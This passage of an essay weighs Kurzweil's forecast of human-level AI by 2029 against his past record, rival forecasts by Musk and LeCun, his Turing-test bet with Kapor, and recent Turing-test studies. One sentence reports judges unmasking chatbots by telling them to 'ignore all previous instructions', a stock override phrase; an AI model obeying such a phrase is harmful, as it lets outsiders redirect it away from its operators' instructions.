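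He also told Rogan that the sun and wind would supply all our energy within ten years, or by 2034. In 2008 he had said that solar power alone would do it by 2028. He had also predicted a solar tipping point around 2010. A reader defending him in the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil* argued that this was nearly right, since solar power matched grid prices in Spain in 2012.

Solar supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and wind about 8 percent. Electricity makes up only about a fifth of the energy people use, so together they covered roughly 3 percent of the total. Reaching 100 percent in ten years would take five doublings, one every two years, but solar has lately been doubling about every three years, and wind more slowly. At solar's pace, this would take 15 years if growth never slowed and demand stayed flat. Ships, aircraft and steelworks would also have to switch to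 electricity or to fuels made with it. Kurzweil correctly predicted that solar would grow much faster than most energy analysts expected, but he was wrong about how soon it would replace all other energy sources.

### What carries over to 2029

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI has not slipped, unlike the other two. This counts only modestly in his favor, because the deadline has not arrived and the longevity date also looked firm until it came close.

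His overall score is a poor guide to this one forecast, because his accuracy varies by subject. The five statements that all of Armstrong's 2019 assessors marked false were about three-dimensional phone calls, virtual reality and simulated touch. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change and did much better on software. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps for ordinary conversation had arrived by about 2019, as he predicted, and the commenter doubted that anyone in 1999 could have foreseen this from the methods of the time.

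Kurzweil's best AI prediction was about chess. In a book he wrote in the 1980s, he said a computer would beat the world champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. Chess suited his method unusually well because programmers already knew how to search through possible moves, faster chips let the program search further, and nobody could dispute who had won. No single test shows whether a computer matches the best human in every field, and in 1999 nobody had a program that would do that if it ran faster.

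His software predictions have also been too early. He expected people to create most text by speech recognition by 2009, but most people still type. He had founded a speech-recognition company in 1982 and knew the problem well. He also expected telephones that translate speech in the early 2000s, and Luu judged the technology still basically hopeless in 2010.

Some readers of Armstrong's results wondered whether Kurzweil is usually right but ten years early, or whether things take twice as long as he expects. The first rule would move his date for human-level AI to 2039, and the second to 2059. Armstrong doubted that any consistent rule would emerge. The rapid gains in AI since 2024 are better evidence about 2029 than a correction based on old predictions about jewelry and roads.

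Kurzweil's record is weakest on forecasts that involve physical work. In his 1999 book, he predicted that by 2019 reliable household robots would be everywhere and computers would do most of the driving. Neither had happened by then. If "any person" in his 2029 forecast includes plumbers and surgeons, the forecast depends on the kind of progress he has most often expected too soon.

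## Earlier and later forecasts, and how 2029 will be judged

Elon Musk thought Kurzweil's date was too late. Replying to a clip of the Rogan interview, he wrote on X that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", and by 2029 smarter than all humans combined. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported the post in *Elon Musk* (2024). About a week later Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied "No." He wrote that an AI that smart could teach itself to drive in 20 hours of practice, "like any 17-year-old". He also pointed out that millions of hours of labeled driving data had still not produced a reliable self-driving car, as quoted in VCPost's *Elon Musk Says AI Will 'Probably' be Smarter Than 'All Humans Combined'* (2024).

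### Musk's moving date

Musk gave his reasons in an April 2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reports that Musk expected AI to overtake any one human around the end of 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, quotes more of the interview in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026), including Musk's claim that AI hardware was growing at least tenfold a year and that software breakthroughs added to this growth.

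That is the strongest argument for an early date, because bigger purchases and better methods have mattered more than the cheaper chips on Kurzweil's chart. But Musk overstated the pace, since Epoch AI estimates that chip capacity has grown only about 3.3-fold a year.

No such AI had appeared by the end of 2025. Three months later, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games whose rules the player has to work out. People could solve all of them, but the leading models scored under 1 percent. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also marks Musk's forecast as missed.

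Musk has kept making much the same forecast with later dates. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) traces Musk's dates back to 2017, and NDTV (2026) quotes the date he gave at Davos in January 2026.

| Forecast made | What Musk expected | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI better than people at everything by 2030 to 2040 | 13 to 23 years |
| April 2024 | Smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | 21 months |
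| January 2026 | Smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 11 to 23 months |
| August 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 | 16 months |
| September 2026 | Ahead in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | 15 to 27 months |

Mehta thinks Musk's timeline keeps shrinking, while Marcus thinks Musk keeps quietly pushing it back. The timeline did shrink between 2017 and 2024, but since then his predicted date has stayed roughly one to two years away. His August forecast also excludes anything that requires "shaping atoms", meaning physical work. Musk's latest outside date is a year before Kurzweil's 2029 deadline, so if Musk is right, Kurzweil will be too.

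In January 2026 Kurzweil responded to forecasts of earlier dates by saying that people would not be convinced in 2026. He was predicting opinion as much as ability, as he was when he told Laporte that people would argue until 2029. His prediction has held up so far, since critics such as Marcus remain unconvinced.

### LeCun's teenager

LeCun's argument is about how little practice people need. In slides dated 28 March 2024, LeCun (2024) also gave the examples of a ten-year-old who can learn to clear the dinner table in one go and a house cat that can plan complex actions. A teenager driving for the first time already knows that a wet road is slippery and that a child may be chasing a rolling ball. A program that needs millions of hours of examples probably lacks this knowledge, so it is likely to fail in situations the examples did not cover. More examples would then help only slowly, because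 the variety of odd things that can happen on a road is endless.

LeCun thinks the teenager's 17 years of looking at things and bumping into them teach exactly what the machines are missing, so he can accept that the teenager has had this head start. A better objection is that a machine may drive well without learning as a person does. When LeCun wrote, Waymo's cars were already carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix and San Francisco, though only in areas the company had mapped. Kurzweil's forecast is about what AI can do, so a system that learns slowly but has enough data could satisfy much of it. But people also learn unfamiliar jobs in a few weeks, and a machine that matches any person would have to do the same.

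Another of LeCun's objections bears on Kurzweil's chart. Business Today's *Godfather of AI shuts down Elon Musk* (2024) quotes him as saying in 2023 that there is "no process in the real world that is exponential for very long". The price of computing has been an exception, falling exponentially for more than eighty years, though more slowly in some decades. LeCun was arguing against the idea of an AI that improves itself without limit, and his remark is a stronger objection to that idea than to Kurzweil's forecast for 2029.

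LeCun has since left Meta to start AMI Labs, and he considers language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said there were still no robots that could do a task without training for it and no cars that could drive themselves anywhere. He also conceded that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where the sequences are predictable, but said most real-world events are much harder to predict than language, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He wants to build "world models", which would learn physical laws and cause and effect and use them to predict what an action will do.

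In a 2026 conversation with Manyika in the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun said he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything", but that learning from video is much harder for systems than learning from text.

LeCun's objection has become narrower since 2024, and later results weaken part of it. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent. Scores had been near zero eight months earlier. The benchmark tests whether models can work out unfamiliar rules by trying things, which is close to what LeCun thought such models were bad at. Its games are very small, though, and mistakes in them have no physical consequences.

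### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil has agreed to one formal test with a 2029 deadline. In 2002 he and Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, made the first bet on Long Bets, a project of the Long Now Foundation. Kapor bet that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

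*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets much stricter rules than any Turing test a chatbot has passed so far. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on a three-person committee or send someone in their place, and together they choose the third member. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil by text for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The computer and the foils may all invent a life story.

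Afterward, each judge decides whether each candidate is human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the foils.

A session consists of at least three such trials, but the rules don't say how many the computer must pass, which could decide the bet. If the judges couldn't tell the computer from the foils and ranked everyone at random, it would pass the ranking only somewhat more than half the time. Such a computer would probably pass at least one of three trials but would need luck to pass all three. The committee will have to settle this before the final session in 2029. The bet is still open, and Kurzweil wins if a computer passes at any time before the end of that year.

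Kurzweil has been slow to claim that his forecast has come true. He posted a transcript of his conversation with Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian boy in 2014, and found it lacking. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) adds that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

Kapor argued that a computer would fail the test because it has no body. He thought most of what people know about heat, hunger or embarrassment is never written down, so a machine could read a whole library without learning it, and a smart judge could expose the gap by asking about such experiences. Kurzweil replied that no set of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed test without intelligence "at a fully human level". Experiments since then have weakened both arguments.

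### Turing tests so far

The best-known results come from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first released in 2025. Judges had five minutes to question a person and a machine at the same time. The participants were 126 students and 158 online workers, who took turns as judges and human witnesses. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73 percent of its games. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56 percent and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 percent. ELIZA's lower rate shows that the judges could spot a weak machine at least some of the time.

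The models got these scores after Jones and Bergen told them to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Without that role, GPT-4.5 won 36 percent of the time and LLaMa 38 percent. A human witness given the same instructions might also have done better.

Questions about human experience, which Kapor favored, were among the least effective. Many people have written about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, and the models were trained on that writing. Judges did better when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Only 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, so a model could win without showing much of either. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". That undermines Kurzweil's claim that a machine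 needs full human intelligence to pass, at least when the test is short.

Longer tests have not yet enabled judges to reliably tell AI from humans. Jones and Bergen repeated their test with 15-minute games, and GPT-5 won 59 percent of them. We can infer little about the effect of the extra time from the drop from 73 percent, because the model had also changed. In Finland, Segersven and Henttonen (2026, *Cultural Competence in Context*) ran 36 games in Finnish, each lasting between 30 and 100 minutes. They had expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because it had been trained on far less Finnish than English. The judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3.

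The Finnish games were less demanding than their length suggests. Each participant judged one game while answering questions in another, and a typical judge asked only five questions. There were so few games that the judges' true accuracy could be as high as two in three. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, which misled them more often than it helped. Questions about memories, feelings and tastes worked slightly better than chance, which gives Kapor a little support.

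Even people who know the person being imitated can struggle to spot the machine. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) gave a language model access to ten years of one author's private messages and had it impersonate him to 20 friends and colleagues in chats of up to ten minutes. They picked the real author 13 times, which is not clearly better than guessing. Machines are still less convincing in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged recorded conversations correctly 73 percent of the time.

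AI judges can also find clues in text. Given two conversations in *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 identified the one between two humans 78 percent of the time. Kapor can't use such help, because the rules of his bet bar judges whose intelligence a machine has enhanced, even from outside the body.

None of these experiments gave judges close to two hours with each candidate. With that long, a judge can return to an earlier answer and check whether the life story still holds together, or spend an hour on jailbreaks. The judges in 2029 will probably also be better prepared than students earning course credit. Still, in September 2025, before most of the longer tests, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. On a related question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, their median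 date was 11 April 2029. That puts the chance of passing by the end of that year only a little above even, so forecasters seem to regard the Kapor bet as the easier of the two.

### What AI can and can't do in December 2026

The strongest evidence for Kurzweil comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had stood unproved since 1859. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". On this evidence, AI working with a mathematician has passed Kurzweil's standard in one field, and AI working alone is close.

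Marcus had written in early September that AI had met approximately none of the ten challenges he once set for it, some of which ordinary people could meet. That count looks hard to defend now, because one of the ten was to turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check. His other complaints have held up better, since models still make things up and haven't written a novel that deserves a Pulitzer Prize. Making things up matters in ordinary jobs too, because if an assistant invents one invoice in a hundred, someone has to check all hundred.

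AI is much further behind in physical work. When Marcus asked the roboticist Rodney Brooks about Musk's plans for a billion humanoid robots, Brooks answered that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1 percent as productive as a person, and that they were hardly improving. Brooks has doubted humanoids for years, and a robot doesn't need legs to be useful. But if he is even roughly right, robotics would have to improve faster than language models have for a robot plumber to match the best human by 2029, even though robotics has less data to learn from and its mistakes can cause physical damage.

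AI Forecast Ledger's record shows a similar divide. Of the five forecasts it had settled by August 2026, the only one that came true was about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses included forecasts that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The sample is small and the site picks the most prominent claims, but it is still easier to predict when a model will pass an exam than when employers will no longer need a worker.

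### Current forecasts

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress on tests and sales. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent in September. These results are a good reason to distrust slow forecasts for mathematics and programming, but a much weaker reason to distrust them for manual work such as plumbing.

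In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When researchers were asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the 69-year difference suggests that many researchers had no firm view.

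Two leaders of Google DeepMind now give dates close to Kurzweil's. In November 2026 Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent. He defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to an October report in the Free Press Journal, and his definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. Neither definition requires manual skill. Hassabis has proposed testing whether a system that has learned only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Passing would convince almost anyone of the system's ability in physics. As leaders of an AI company, both men gain from excitement about AI, though Todd's results suggest that such people have lately been less wrong than their critics.

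Kurzweil could therefore win his bet with Kapor well before 2029 while the forecast he gave Rogan remains unfulfilled. Legg's minimal AGI could also arrive by 2029, since it requires only typical human ability at mental work. By then AI may beat the best specialists at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as proofs and code. It is harder to say whether AI will beat them at writing novels or running a business for months without supervision. In September 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave AI only a 12 percent chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website before 2030.

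AI is least likely to be ready for surgery and plumbing by 2029. Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on judges and a deadline for the Turing test, but nobody has done so for the claim that AI will match any person. If a machine passes the test in 2029 but can't do plumbing, Kurzweil's foundation will get the $20,000, and he and his critics will still have to argue about whether AI can match any person.
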